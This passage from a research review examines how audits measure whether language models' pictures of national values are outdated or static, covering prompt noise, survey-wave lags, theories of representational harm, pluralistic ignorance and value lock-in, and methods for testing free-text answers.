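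Here $\sigma_{\text{seed}}$ is the standard deviation of the answers when the same prompt is repeated ten times, $\sigma_{\text{prompt}}$ is the standard deviation across 30 wordings of the instructions, and $\sigma_{\text{culture}}$ is the standard deviation across the 12 models' average answers. A ratio above 1 means the noise is larger than the typical difference between models.

The ratio was above 1 in 49 of 117 valid cases (42%) and reached 5.56 in the worst case. GPT-4o's ratio was above 1 on six of the ten questions, but the smaller GPT-4o-mini's was on only two. Changing the tone of the instructions from neutral to friendly or combative moved Mistral-7B by up to 2.41 units on the map, but Qwen2.5-3B by only 0.11. The shift of 2.41 is about as large as the distance between GPT-4o and the average country in Tao and colleagues' study when the prompt named no country.

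The 42% should be read with some caution. Nine of the 12 models were small, and the three commercial ones had a much lower median ratio (0.46, against 1.05 for the others). Adding the two kinds of noise also overstates their combined effect if they are independent. For example, two noise terms of 0.6 sum to 1.2 but combine to 0.85 under the usual rule for independent errors. Nguyen and Ahmad chose the sum as a cautious upper limit.

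More importantly, the ratio compares noise with differences between models. If all 12 models gave similar answers to a question, even slight noise would produce a high ratio, although the measurement might easily distinguish Sweden from Egypt. The study is therefore a strong reason not to rank models by their apparent culture, but a weaker reason to avoid comparing a model's description of Egypt with a survey of Egyptians.

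The same study also shows why auditors should keep the survey's original wording. The researchers first asked about "the role of God", partly to avoid refusals, and this was the noisiest question. When they returned to the survey's "How important is God in your life?", its median ratio fell from 1.45 to 0.95. Auditors should also count refusals. Llama3.1-8B refused the questions on homosexuality and abortion in all 30 wordings, and AceGPT-7B, a model built for Arabic speakers, refused the one on national pride. Answers on these subjects account for much of the distance between countries on the map, so leaving out refusals can remove the most informative answers.

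### The same model, near to Americans or far from them

How answers are generated matters as much as the wording. In *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, Libovický (2026) put 143 questions from the World Values Survey to four small models. He varied whether the model had to explain its reasoning before answering, and whether it always chose the most probable next word or picked words at random according to their probability.

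With reasoning and random sampling, Mistral's average squared difference from American opinion was 0.022, similar to the differences between Western countries (0.009 to 0.024). With reasoning but no random sampling, it was 0.188, far more than the difference between Germany and Iran (0.069). A researcher could therefore have reported that Mistral closely resembled Americans or that it resembled them less than Iranians do. Libovický needed about 100 repeated answers for a stable average, while most of the studies he reviewed had used between one and ten.

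He also found that a model can match the average answer to each question and still combine the answers in an unrealistic way. People who want religion to play a bigger role in society are more likely to think that mothers of young children should stay at home, but there are many exceptions. The models' answers followed such patterns too rigidly. In Mistral's best match with American averages, the pattern of correlations was 1.62 away from the American one, whereas the human populations were only 0.64 to 0.95 apart. Tests that ask for percentages one question at a time can't detect this error because they don't measure which opinions go together.

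### Why stated percentages look more stable

Liu and colleagues reworded their prompts and found correlations above 0.96 between the old and new response distributions. Defenders of survey-based tests can point to this result, and Daryani and colleagues cite it to support their own method.

The results differ partly because Khan and colleagues' models had to pick an answer, while Liu and colleagues' had to state the percentage for every answer. If a new wording changes a model's estimate from 51% "agree" and 49% "disagree" to 49% and 51%, the percentages hardly change, but a model forced to choose would switch sides. Models can also state a group's opinions in percentages but fail to reproduce them when generating individual answers. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024) introduced the term *knowledge-to-simulation gap* for this problem.

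A correlation of 0.96 between prompt wordings may not be high enough for tests of change. It leaves a typical discrepancy of $\sqrt{1-0.96^2} = 0.28$ standard deviations. If a model's percentages have a standard deviation of 20 points, rewording the prompt would typically shift each one by five or six points, which is often more than opinion moves between two surveys. Correlation also doesn't detect shifts that affect all estimates equally.

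Stated percentages are therefore the better way to measure how a model describes a society, but each study still has to test its own wording. Daryani and colleagues used the same instructions in all ten repetitions, so their results don't show what other instructions would have produced. They accept that a model may contain historical information their simple prompt failed to bring out.

### A lag that can't be negative

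Because no survey wave is newer than the newest, random errors can make a model look out of date but never ahead of its time. Daryani and colleagues give no baseline for this effect, but one follows from the number of surveys per country. Imagine a model whose closest wave is pure luck. In a country with three waves, it would be 0, 1 or 2 waves behind with equal probability, or 1 on average. With four waves, the average is 1.5. Of the 36 countries in this part of the study, 22 have three waves and 14 have four, so the expected lag is

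$$\frac{22\times1+14\times1.5}{36}\approx1.19 \text{ waves}$$

By chance alone, the newest wave would fit best in 30% of countries. The table shows this baseline beside the lags Daryani and colleagues reported, with their 95% confidence intervals.

| | Average lag in waves | Newest wave fits best |
|---|---|---|
| Pure luck | 1.19 | 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.97 (0.69 to 1.25) | 36% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.89 (0.61 to 1.19) | 42% |
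| Qwen3.6-Plus | 0.69 (0.39 to 1.03) | 58% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.67 (0.39 to 0.94) | 56% |

Claude's lag could be due to chance and GPT's is borderline, while Gemini and Qwen do better than chance. All four intervals exclude zero, but that means little because the measured quantity can't be negative.

Even a model that is up to date on average would show a lag if its estimates were noisy. Suppose a country moved the same distance between each of three survey waves, and the model's estimates are centred on the newest wave, with normally distributed errors whose standard deviation is twice that distance. The estimates would be closest to the newest wave in 60% of cases, the middle one in 17% and the oldest in 23%. The average lag would be 0.63 waves, which is close to the results for Gemini and Qwen. Errors of that size are realistic for the countries that changed more slowly, which moved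 about 0.08 units on the map between surveys six years apart, while the models' average errors were 0.15 to 0.24.

The distances suggest that the models have fairly recent information. Gemini's answers were on average 0.155 from the newest wave, 0.186 from the one before and 0.226 from the one before that. The other models' distances also grew with the age of the survey, which wouldn't happen if the match were due to chance. The evidence for a real lag is strongest for Claude, because its answers were almost equally close to the two newest waves.

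Errors in where a model places countries can also hide the fact that its information is out of date. Most countries moved towards secular and self-expression values, and Qwen placed countries too far towards both. Its answers would therefore tend to be close to the newest wave even if its information were old. This may be why Qwen, the least accurate of the four models, matched the newest wave most often.

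A better measure would allow a model to be ahead of a society as well as behind it. For example, an auditor could draw a line through a country's survey results, extend it past the latest survey, and find the date at which the line best matches the model's answer. Random errors would then largely cancel out across countries, but errors from describing the wrong place would not.

### Movement that comes from noise

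Noise can make a stable country appear to move, because the distance between two estimates can't be negative. If each estimate had an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.07 on each axis, two estimates of the same position would be 0.12 apart on average. In Daryani and colleagues' study, the models' estimates for the four stable countries moved by 0.113 to 0.170, a range that includes 0.12.

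Averaging ten answers should have reduced random error, so noise may not explain all of this movement. But the evidence is thin either way, because the number of stable countries depends heavily on the cut-off. The researchers counted a country as stable if it moved less than 0.13 units per decade. At 0.10, only two countries would qualify, and at 0.16 at least twelve would.

The false changes that Saha and colleagues found on single questions raise the same doubt. Their threshold of 0.03 allows for sampling error in the surveys but not for noise in the model's answers, and they asked each question only once. A simple control would be to ask about the same year twice, with slightly different wording, and measure how much the answers differ. Only a larger difference between years would count as a false change.

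The finding that models understate large changes is much better supported. Noise tends to exaggerate the movement in a model's estimates, so the real shortfall may be larger than measured. The largest surveyed shifts are likely to include some sampling error, which biases the result in the other direction. But an error of about 0.03 can't explain why models miss more than half of a shift of 0.20.

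### Surveys that are older than the models

None of these studies can show whether a model released in 2026 describes the present accurately. Wave 7 of the World Values Survey closed in April 2024, according to the European Values Study, but most countries' data are several years older. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, from July 2026, still had to use this wave because it was the most recent.

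Wave 8 is under way, and the organisers planned it for 2024 to 2026, according to the Center for Political Studies' *WVS World Values Survey*. Countries are at very different stages:

- Indonesian researchers have finished their interviews, according to World Values Survey Indonesia.
- The South African team also seems to have finished. *Tracking the Pulse of the People* reports that it has sent its data to the organisers.
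- The Policy Institute at King's and its partners received £1 million to survey the United Kingdom in 2026.
- Much of Europe is also due in 2026, under a cooperation agreement published by the European Values Study (2023). Interviews for the European part began in a first country in December 2025, according to the European Values Study's *Survey 2026*.

In May 2026, the World Values Survey's news page listed a call for researchers to join Wave 8 but no release of its data.

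Until those data appear, a gap between a model's estimate and the latest survey could be a model error or a change in opinion since the survey. For example, a 2018 survey might have found that 55% of people accepted divorce, while a model now estimates 65%. Daryani and colleagues' data allow a partial check. Three of the models they tested placed countries too far towards self-expression, and most of this excess is probably a real error. Most countries had been moving in that direction, so the models may have reflected more recent opinion, but in that case naming the year of the survey should have removed most of the excess. GPT's fell only from 0.085 to 0.073 and Qwen's from 0.118 to 0.087, while Claude's rose slightly.

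Old surveys are less of a problem for measuring change alignment, because later events don't affect whether a model can reproduce the change between 2000 and 2018. But the surveys are years apart, so they would miss a brief reversal between two of them. Published results may also have been in a model's training data, so a good score could partly reflect memorization. Wave 8 will offer a cleaner test of models whose training ended before its release.

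### What a national average leaves out

Anthropologists have a more basic objection, that a country's average answers describe its culture poorly. In their view, people continually make and dispute culture in particular situations, so a list of national traits misrepresents it even when every item is accurate.

AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens*, examined 20 tests of cultural knowledge and values and identified six recurring flaws:

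- relying on websites whose users are mostly Western and urban
- treating countries as cultures
- letting a few annotators represent a whole group
- reducing moral reasoning to survey scales
- assuming that members of a culture agree
- removing the context from a situation.

For example, they criticise a test that puts Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand under one label.

Many researchers acknowledge such problems. Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman (2025), in *Culture is Not Trivia*, reviewed the self-reported limitations of 57 papers on culture and language technology. Of these papers, 36% used nationality to define a culture, 28% reported that their categories were too coarse to capture variation within a group, and 12% reported that their tests were static. Zhou and colleagues argue that the field lacks a theory of culture, and that localization, or adapting a system to particular users, would often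 be a more realistic goal than cultural competence.

Tests based on the World Values Survey avoid some of these flaws. They use large national samples instead of a few annotators or the users of a website, and a full response distribution preserves disagreement. Comparing several waves also partly addresses the complaint that such tests treat culture as fixed. But these tests still equate cultures with countries and reduce moral judgements to a scale without context. AlKhamissi and colleagues accept that the nation can be a useful category, including for regulation, if it is one layer among several.

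An auditor who relies on national averages can miss large changes within a country. Suppose half the population lives in cities, and 50% of both urban and rural residents accept divorce. Twenty years later, the share is 70% in the cities and 30% in the countryside. The national figure is still 50%, so a test based on it would classify the country as stable, and a model that reported no change would score well. The full national distribution of responses wouldn't reveal the urban-rural split either.

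Survey sample sizes limit how far an auditor can break results down by age, region or religion. With 1,200 respondents, a national percentage near 50% has a margin of error of about three points. For a group of 200 respondents, the margin is about seven points, and for a change between two surveys with 200 respondents each from that group, it is about ten. Auditors can therefore check a few large groups for large changes, but they will need other evidence for small minorities.

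### Checks before acting on a result

Before a developer changes a model or a regulator acts on a finding, the result should pass these checks:

- **Wording:** The finding holds under several prompts and answer orders, with the survey's own questions, and the report gives the spread of results and the number of refusals.
- **Repetition:** The auditor has asked about the same country and year more than once, and the claimed change is larger than the differences between those answers.
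- **Lag:** Any reported lag is clearly longer than random errors would produce.
- **Date:** The report gives the year of each country's latest survey and makes no claim about the years after it without newer evidence.
- **Groups:** The auditor has checked whether the national figure hides opposite trends in large groups, where the sample allows it.
- **Independence:** The auditor chose the questions, prompts and thresholds before seeing the results, and someone else has tried to overturn the finding.

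## Judging when an outdated or static picture harms people

A finding that passes all these checks shows that a model is wrong, but not necessarily that the error harms anyone. Suppose a model's ten-year-old picture of the Netherlands puts the share of Dutch adults who have signed a petition ten percentage points too low. It is hard to name anyone who is worse off. An error of the same size about how many Saudi men accept women's employment might leave a woman without a job.

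Four questions lead from an error to a harm:

- Whom does the answer describe? A national average covers everyone, but a wrong one may matter only to some, such as divorced women or religious minorities. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) argues that one-dimensional portrayals do most damage to groups that have long had to put up with them.
- What does the answer convey about them? "In 2012, 38% accepted divorce" and "they are a conservative people" may come from the same survey, but only the first has a date and leaves room for disagreement.
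- Who reads it? The reader might be a member of the group, a foreign employer, or a specialist who knows better.
- What follows? The reader may change a belief, feel insulted, make a different decision, or do nothing.

How many of these questions an auditor has to answer depends on what counts as harm, and researchers disagree about that.

### Harm in the output or harm in the reader

Many researchers treat representational harm as something a system does. In *On Measures of Biases and Harms in NLP* (natural language processing), Dev, Sheng and colleagues (2022) sort it into stereotyping, disparagement, dehumanization, erasure and worse service for some groups, and match 43 existing tests to these categories. This approach suits auditors, who can collect and label a model's outputs, but the labels don't show whether those outputs affected anyone.

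Chien and Danks (2024), in *Beyond Behaviorist Representational Harms*, argue that representational harm is a change in how people think or feel about a group, which may be their own. In one of their examples, an algorithm rates someone as a credit risk, but the person still gets the loan. If the rating is wrong and makes them think less of themselves, it has harmed them even though they lost no money. Chien and Danks suggest measuring such changes with psychologists' questionnaires, such as those on stress or social anxiety. They admit that users won't fill in a questionnaire after every conversation, so developers will often have to infer the changes from behaviour.

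Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025) connect the two views in *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*. Speech act theory, which the philosopher J. L. Austin developed, treats speaking as a way of doing things. "Can you pass the salt?" consists of words, makes a request, and may result in someone passing the salt. Similarly, a model's output can stereotype a group, which is the system's behaviour, and this behaviour can have effects. It is a representational harm when it strengthens a harmful social hierarchy, which gives some groups more status, power or opportunity than others.

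Corvi and colleagues define three kinds of behaviour that have this effect. The examples here are invented.

- *Stereotyping* presents the members of a group as similar to each other and different from outsiders, and treats the shared trait as a sign of genuine membership. The trait can be flattering. "Filipinos are devout" makes a secular Filipino seem less Filipino.
- *Demeaning* takes power or standing away from a group by presenting it as different, without making the trait a sign of genuine membership. "Voters there are too childish for democracy" is an example.
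- *Erasing* makes a hierarchy look simpler or more uniform than it is, as in "There are no atheists in Egypt."

The accounts differ on whether harm occurs when a reader sees a stereotyped answer and laughs it off. It does if harm is a kind of output, but not if harm is a change in someone's mind. Corvi and colleagues end up close to the first view, because they hold that an output strengthens the hierarchy at the moment the system generates it. This is the weakest part of their account, because they call the strengthening a real-world impact even though nobody could observe it in a single answer.

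A rule can avoid this dispute by treating certain outputs as risks. Speeding is an offence even though most speeding drivers hurt nobody, because there is good evidence that speed causes crashes. A rule against outdated descriptions needs similar evidence that they tend to hurt people.

Temporal flattening is also hard to capture with definitions that apply to one output at a time. If a model gives the same estimate for two different years, neither estimate stereotypes anybody by itself. Dev and colleagues allow for this, because they expect the effects of stereotyping and erasure to be clearer across many outputs than in one.

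### A past position read as a people's nature

*Psychological essentialism* is the belief that members of a group share deep-seated properties that make them what they are. Haslam and Whelan (2008), in *Human Natures*, reviewed research that gives this belief a central role in stereotyping, prejudice and discrimination. The connection depends on the form the belief takes. People may see a group as a natural kind, like a species, or as a unit with a common core. Those who see it as a unit tend to have a lower opinion of it, especially if they also see it as a natural kind. Some essentialist beliefs, however, involve no contempt.

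Daryani and colleagues see temporal flattening as a source of essentialist beliefs. But few users would notice that a model's picture is static, since most ask about one date, usually the present. Essentialism is therefore more likely to come from the wording. The phrase "they are a traditional people" supports the idea of a fixed national character much more than an old percentage with its year attached, even if the phrase rests on newer data.

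Such wording can be hard to recognize as a problem. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) points out that stereotyped outputs often look neutral or even kind. A phrase like "a warm, family-centred people" could imply to a childless woman that she doesn't belong. The paper also warns of *stereotype threat*, in which people who know of a negative stereotype about their group perform worse under the pressure it creates.

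### Leaving out the people who changed their society

Before a society changes, some of its members have usually argued for the change or already live differently from the rest. A static picture of the society leaves them out. Whether this counts as erasure depends on the definition, and earlier definitions, such as a "lack of adequate representation", are too vague to test.

Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP*, list six things that anyone who alleges erasure should specify. Their own example is a computer-written news summary reporting that a man "died in an officer-involved shooting". The table compares it with an invented case, in which a user asks how a country came to accept women's employment and the model replies that "attitudes softened as the economy grew".

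| | News summary | Invented answer |
|---|---|---|
| Target: who or what disappears | The role of the police | Women who campaigned or took the first jobs |
| Object of analysis: where it happens | The summary | The model's answer |
| Base knowledge: what the text should reflect | The original article | Histories and surveys of the country |
| Background conditions: the pattern to avoid repeating | News media playing down police violence | Histories that treat women as bystanders |
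| Alternative: a better version | "Police officers shot and killed him" | An answer that describes the campaigns |
| De-emphasis: how the text hides the target | The wording omits who fired | The change seems to happen by itself |

Liu, Goel and colleagues criticize an earlier test of "geographic erasure" that compared how often a model names each country with that country's share of the world's English speakers. They argue that it is unclear why the two should match. The same objection applies to comparing a model's percentages with a survey's. A gap between them counts as erasure only if someone can specify who disappears and why that matters.

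A static picture can erase people even when nobody campaigned for the change. If values change mainly because younger generations replace older ones, as Inglehart thought, it erases the young. A system can also describe the majority accurately and still leave out a minority. Dev and colleagues give the example of American surgeons, most of whom are men, and argue that a system should still represent the women among them.

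### Describing other people as if they lived in the past

The anthropologist Johannes Fabian noticed that his colleagues would share months of daily life with people and then write about them as if they belonged to an earlier age. In *Time and the Other* (1983), he called this the *denial of coevalness* (coevalness means living in the same time). Such writing ranks societies without openly insulting anyone, because saying that people live as "we" did a century ago implies that they have catching up to do and little to teach. Even the word "still" can imply this, as in "women there still marry young".

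A model that describes every country as it was seven years ago is out of date, but it places no country behind another, so the lag alone is not a denial of coevalness. To find one, an auditor would have to compare the model's lag across countries, or check whether the model describes debates and recent events in some countries but only customs in others.

Published measurements don't show that models place some societies further in the past than others. Daryani and colleagues report lags averaged across all countries. Three of their four models also placed countries too far towards self-expression on average, which is closer to making societies look too modern. The models that Saha and colleagues tested were less accurate about large changes in the Middle East than in the West, but an inaccurate estimate can be too modern or too old. For now, the history of anthropology provides better evidence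 that harm can arise this way than tests of models do.

### False beliefs about what everyone else thinks

Sometimes most people privately hold an opinion but wrongly believe that most others disagree, which social scientists call *pluralistic ignorance*. It can hold back change, because people who fear disapproval act against their own views. An outdated description of a society could reinforce this mistaken belief.

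The best evidence comes from an experiment that involved no AI. For *Misperceived Social Norms* (2020), Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott recruited 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh, in groups of 30 from the same neighbourhood. In an anonymous survey, 87% agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. They then rewarded the men for guessing correctly how many others in the room had agreed. About three quarters guessed too low, although the average man knew half of the others.

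The researchers told a random half of the men the true number. Each man then chose between a gift card and signing his wife up for a job-matching app. Three to five months later, the researchers called the men to ask what their wives had done since.

In a separate experiment, a Saudi survey company offered about 300 female job-seekers a choice between interviewing people by phone from home and interviewing them face to face in shopping malls, which paid 20% more. Before making the offer, it told a random group of the women that 82% of young married men in a national survey supported women's right to work outside the home.

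| | Without the information | Effect of the information |
|---|---|---|
| Man signs his wife up for the job app | 23% | +9 points |
| Wife has applied for a job outside the home | 6% | +10 points |
| Wife has had an interview for one | 1% | +5 points |
| Woman chooses the job outside the home | 18% | +15 points |
| Woman turns up for that job | 15% | +11 points |

The increase in sign-ups came entirely from men who had underestimated the others' support, as one would expect if the correction caused it. The researchers couldn't detect an effect on whether wives had a job a few months later, but their sample was too small to rule one out.

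The misperception extended beyond Riyadh. In the national survey of about 1,500 men, 92% underestimated the support. Politeness doesn't seem to explain the high support, because estimated support was still 80% when the researchers hid each man's answer by asking only how many statements on a list he agreed with. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers* largely confirmed the underestimation among students at King Saud University, but found quite different patterns for questions about how women's work affects the family. So a finding about one norm doesn't necessarily apply to closely related ones.

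The experiment shows that correcting a false belief can change behaviour, but not what happens when someone creates or repeats one. If a model confirms a man's false belief, his behaviour may stay the same, and the harm would then be the missed chance to correct him. This is still the strongest of the four routes, because it leads to a measurable outcome that people want, such as a job.

Two other findings make the risk more plausible. Bursztyn and colleagues found that misperceptions were largest among men who rarely discussed the subject with friends and relatives, and people may well ask a chatbot about subjects they avoid with friends. Models also seem to learn what people believe about each other, as *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (2026) reports for climate policy. A model that presented perceived support as actual support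 would repeat the misperception to the people who hold it.

### Value lock-in

If many people learned about their own society from the same outdated model, the effects could accumulate. *Value lock-in* is the risk that a model will preserve the norms of its training period and make them harder to change. English speakers used to call any unknown doctor "he", and a writing assistant trained then would have kept suggesting it. Retraining on newer text can help, but it works less well if the old model has influenced the people who wrote that text.

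Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, study this feedback loop, starting with a mathematical model. Each user collects evidence about some unknown quantity and tells a language model what they believe. The language model combines everyone's beliefs and reports the result. The users treat this report as independent evidence, although it already contains their own opinions, so they count those opinions twice. They then pass their inflated confidence back to the language model, and the cycle repeats. With $N-1$ users, the group becomes certain of something false if

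$$(N-1)\,\lambda_1\lambda_2 > 1$$

where $\lambda_1$ is the weight the language model gives to each user's belief and $\lambda_2$ is the weight each user gives to the language model's. A weight of 1 means trusting another's belief as much as one's own. With 100 users, weights just above 0.1 are enough. With a million users, 0.001 would do, which would make lock-in almost inevitable for any popular chatbot. Qiu and colleagues point out that the weights probably shrink as the group grows, because people give less weight to each voice in a large crowd.

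A more important limit is that the unknown quantity never changes in this mathematical model, whereas lock-in matters most for norms that do change. A simple calculation suggests what might happen then. Suppose that people estimate a norm once a year, giving weight $w$ to a chatbot that repeats last year's public estimate and weight $1-w$ to fresh evidence. If the norm rises steadily, the public estimate falls behind by

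$$\frac{w}{1-w}\ \text{years}$$

The delay is one year if people rely equally on both sources, and four years if they give the chatbot 80% of the weight. The loop delays people's understanding of their society, but it makes an old belief permanent only if they ignore all other evidence.

Qiu and colleagues also ran simulations in which 100 copies of a small model, GPT-4.1-Nano, played people with opinions on four controversial topics from an online debating forum. The simulated people repeatedly consulted an "authority", which summarized their own opinions for them. On every topic, they converged on an extreme view. But the same model played both the people and the authority, so the result may reflect how GPT-4.1-Nano summarizes and defers to others. New evidence would also normally bring change, and the simulated people received none.

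The real-world data are 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT through another website over a year. The variety of moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages fell among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. The trend turned downwards at all three version changes the researchers could study. When they followed the most active 1% of users, all six measures pointed to a loss of variety after updates, but only two were statistically significant.

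The researchers say they aren't certain what caused the drops. A new version of a chatbot might change what people use it for, and the topics people write about aren't the same as their beliefs. A year is also too short to show whether a society's values have stopped changing. The logs are therefore weak evidence that conversations became less varied, and no evidence that language models have slowed social change.

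### What experiments on readers have shown

There is direct evidence that AI-written text can change people's attitudes. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 people mock search results on four controversial topics. People who saw an AI summary moved towards its position in their attitudes, intentions and policy support, compared with those who saw none. Summaries at the top of the page changed attitudes more than those in the middle. The experiment measured attitudes to issues and didn't test beliefs about what a population thinks.

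Talking to a chatbot can also change how people feel about a group. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), people felt warmer towards the opposing political party after talking to a bot that spoke for it than after talking to a bot about cats and dogs. On a scale from 1 to 5, the political bots scored 2.83 for contradicting stereotypes, and the cats-and-dogs bots scored 1.33. Friendliness doesn't seem to explain the result, because in one of the experiments the cats-and-dogs bot came across as slightly more empathic. But the bots also differed in topic, so the study doesn't prove that contradicting stereotypes caused the change. It also doesn't show that confirming a stereotype would have the opposite effect.

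Other AI systems can make people's judgements more biased. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* found this for tasks such as judging emotions, and then tested the effect of images from Stable Diffusion, which shows too many White men in well-paid jobs. The study used images and simple judgements, though, so a description of a country may affect people differently.

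*Measuring Machine Learning Harms from Stereotypes Requires Understanding Who Is Harmed* (2024) found that repeatedly seeing stereotypical errors had little immediate practical effect on people. The researchers suspect that such effects are too gradual for a short experiment to detect, but small effects would produce the same result. People did mind the errors. On a scale from 0 to 9, 100 participants rated errors that reinforced a stereotype 0.62 points more harmful than neutral ones. On Chien and Danks's account, this distress could itself be a harm.

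Telling readers that a text comes from an AI may not protect them. Serrano, Pantelidou and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human Sensitivity to Gender Biased AI-Generated Content*, asked Spanish speakers to judge biased statements about gender from Google's autocomplete. Those who knew that some of the material was AI-generated agreed with it as often as those who didn't.

The links specific to outdated descriptions are all inferred. No published experiment seems to have shown people a model's outdated picture of a society and measured what they then believed about it, whether they saw its people as unchangeable, or whether they treated anyone differently. Such an experiment would be fairly cheap. Researchers could randomly assign people to see an outdated answer, a current one or none, then ask them a few weeks later to estimate the survey result.

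### One answer about Saudi Arabia

Suppose a user asks what Saudi men think about women's employment. The model replies that Saudi men have always believed a wife belongs at home, and that a woman who takes a job goes against her culture.

The answer describes Saudi men as a group, but it also affects Saudi women who work or would like to. "Always" makes the belief sound permanent. "Against her culture" treats staying at home as a sign of being genuinely Saudi, so the answer counts as stereotyping under Corvi and colleagues' definition. The answer also erases Saudi men who support women working.

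The answer is clearly wrong, but it may not be out of date, because it might never have been true in the period that surveys cover. Bursztyn and colleagues cite an earlier survey, from 2010–2011, in which 77% of Saudi men supported women working outside the home. The answer resembles what Saudi men wrongly believed about each other, and an auditor who looked for the survey year it matches best could miss that.

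What happens next depends on the reader:

- A Saudi husband who is unsure what his neighbours think may decide not to help his wife look for work. The Riyadh experiment makes this plausible, but doesn't prove it.
- A recruiter at a foreign company may assume that Saudi women won't accept a job and stop contacting them. They would then lose opportunities as well as being misrepresented.
- A Saudi sociologist who knows the surveys will probably believe none of it, but may still feel insulted.

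The same answer is therefore a serious risk in a careers service for Saudi users and a smaller one in a tool for specialists. A better answer would report that 82% of married men aged 18 to 35 supported women's right to work outside the home in 2018, that most of them underestimated this support, and that only 4% had a wife who worked outside the home. Omitting the last figure because it is unflattering would make the country look more changed than it was.

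### When the truth is unwelcome

Suppose acceptance of homosexuality in a country has fallen from 60% to 45%, but a model still reports 60%. An auditor who counts an outdated picture as harmful only if it makes people look backward would miss this error, because it makes the country look more tolerant than it is. But the error could hurt a gay man from that country who applies for asylum, if an official reads that the country is tolerant and doubts his story.

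Correcting the figure also has a risk. If people act on what they think others believe, as they did in Riyadh, accurate news of growing intolerance might encourage the intolerant and silence everyone else. A developer could avoid this only by deciding which changes people should hear about, which would mislead those who need to know the danger they face. It seems better to report the change accurately and include the 45% who disagree with the majority.

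Chien and Danks suggest that depicting less-educated people as less creditworthy may be acceptable if it accurately describes the economy, and that it could help a government design better policy. Removing the association could harm people if they then received loans without the support they needed.

If a model omitted the growing approval of army rule in Bangladesh for the sake of politeness, it would mislead Bangladeshis about their own country. But "Bangladeshis like army rule" would be a false stereotype, since most still thought it was bad in 2018.

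A model can also mislead readers through its choice of accurate facts. It might mention army rule whenever someone asks about Bangladesh, but describe Canada through its music, food and landscapes. Even if every statement were true and properly dated, readers would get a distorted idea of both countries.

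## Testing the text that users actually read

People ask chatbots for a story set in Dhaka, a holiday plan or a geography lesson for twelve-year-olds far more often than they ask what percentage of Bangladeshis approve of army rule. The answers can portray a society without giving any statistics, so a model that estimates survey results well may still misrepresent the same country in this kind of writing.

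For *TALES* (2025), 108 people from 71 cities, towns and villages in India judged stories that six models had written in English and 13 Indian languages. They found at least one misrepresentation in 88% of the stories, according to *Which India Survives Translation?* (2026), although the models answered about 77% of direct questions about the same culture correctly in English. A good score on direct questions therefore doesn't guarantee a good story. The two figures don't necessarily show that models fail to use knowledge they have, as is often assumed, because a story contains many details. If a model gets each detail right 77% of the time, a story with eight independent details will contain a mistake in $1-0.77^8$, or 88%, of cases. *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (2026) provides better evidence of a gap between knowledge and use, reporting that models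 can work out a user's cultural context but fail to use it in their answers.

### Choosing tasks and languages

An auditor can test free text in five steps:

1. Collect tasks that resemble what users of the product ask for.
2. Generate several answers to each task, in the languages those users speak.
3. Mark the answers using a coding sheet, which is a list of features with definitions and examples.
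4. Have people from the society judge whether the marked features are mistakes, and look for others.
5. Measure how far the judges agree before relying on their counts.

Many existing tests start with unrealistic questions. In *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés*, Branco, Silva and colleagues (2026) criticize questions that invite tourist clichés and translated questions that make no sense locally, such as what Chinese people eat at Thanksgiving. They also point out that people who live in Spain don't normally add "in Spain" to a question. A realistic sample should therefore include some prompts that name the country and others where only the language or the details hint at it.

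A prompt can also produce the pattern an auditor is looking for. One of the *TALES* prompts asks for a story about a young person torn between a traditional value and a personal desire. An auditor who used only this prompt would unsurprisingly find that stories about India revolve around tradition.

Testing in local languages is more realistic, but it doesn't necessarily make the answers more accurate. When Eriksson and colleagues repeated part of their test of everyday norms in local languages, the models sometimes distinguished more sharply between societies, but not consistently more accurately. An auditor can separate the effects of language and country by testing every combination, for example by asking about both Egypt and Britain in both Arabic and English.

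### Which places appear

Some tasks leave the choice of country to the model, as when a teacher asks for a lesson on festivals around the world. *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?* (Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados, 2026) tested eight models with 1,320 questions about subjects such as dances, neighbours and political protests. It asked each question in 24 languages, making 31,680 prompts, and told the models to choose a place themselves.

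The models mostly chose a country where the language of the prompt is official, with a share between 43% and 78% depending on the model. Among other countries, Japan came first or joint first for six models and the United States for the other two. In English, the models mentioned Japan more than once for every four answers.

An answer about Mexico counts as local for a Bolivian, so the preference for the user's own language area is of limited help. *Location Not Found* (2026) reports that on questions about leisure and culture, models rarely defaulted to the United States but strongly favoured the most populous country in each language area. On questions about government or language, they defaulted to the United States much more often.

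People also favour some regions over others. In *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks* (2025), people and models had to pick a successful country and write about it. People chose an Asian country 47% of the time, while models did so 57% to 100% of the time, depending on the model. People chose an African country 8% of the time, and only one model ever chose one.

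The narrow choice of countries seems to develop after a model's initial training. Fernandez de Landa and colleagues compared eight other models, only in English, before and after developers tuned them to follow instructions. In seven of the eight, the tuned version spread its answers less evenly across countries.

In *Risks of Cultural Erasure in Large Language Models*, Qadri, Davani and colleagues (2025) tested which places a model leaves out and how it describes the others. They asked PaLM 2, an older Google model, which city to visit for art, history, museums and four other interests. None of its 280 answers named a city in Western, Central or Eastern Africa, Central Asia or the Caribbean, but 49% named one in Southern Europe. London was the only Northern European city named. Southern Asia appeared mainly in answers about spiritual journeys.

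Leaving a place out of these answers isn't automatically a harm, since a request for one city has to exclude the others. The case for harm is stronger when a region appears only in answers about one kind of interest, because the answers then reduce it to a single theme.

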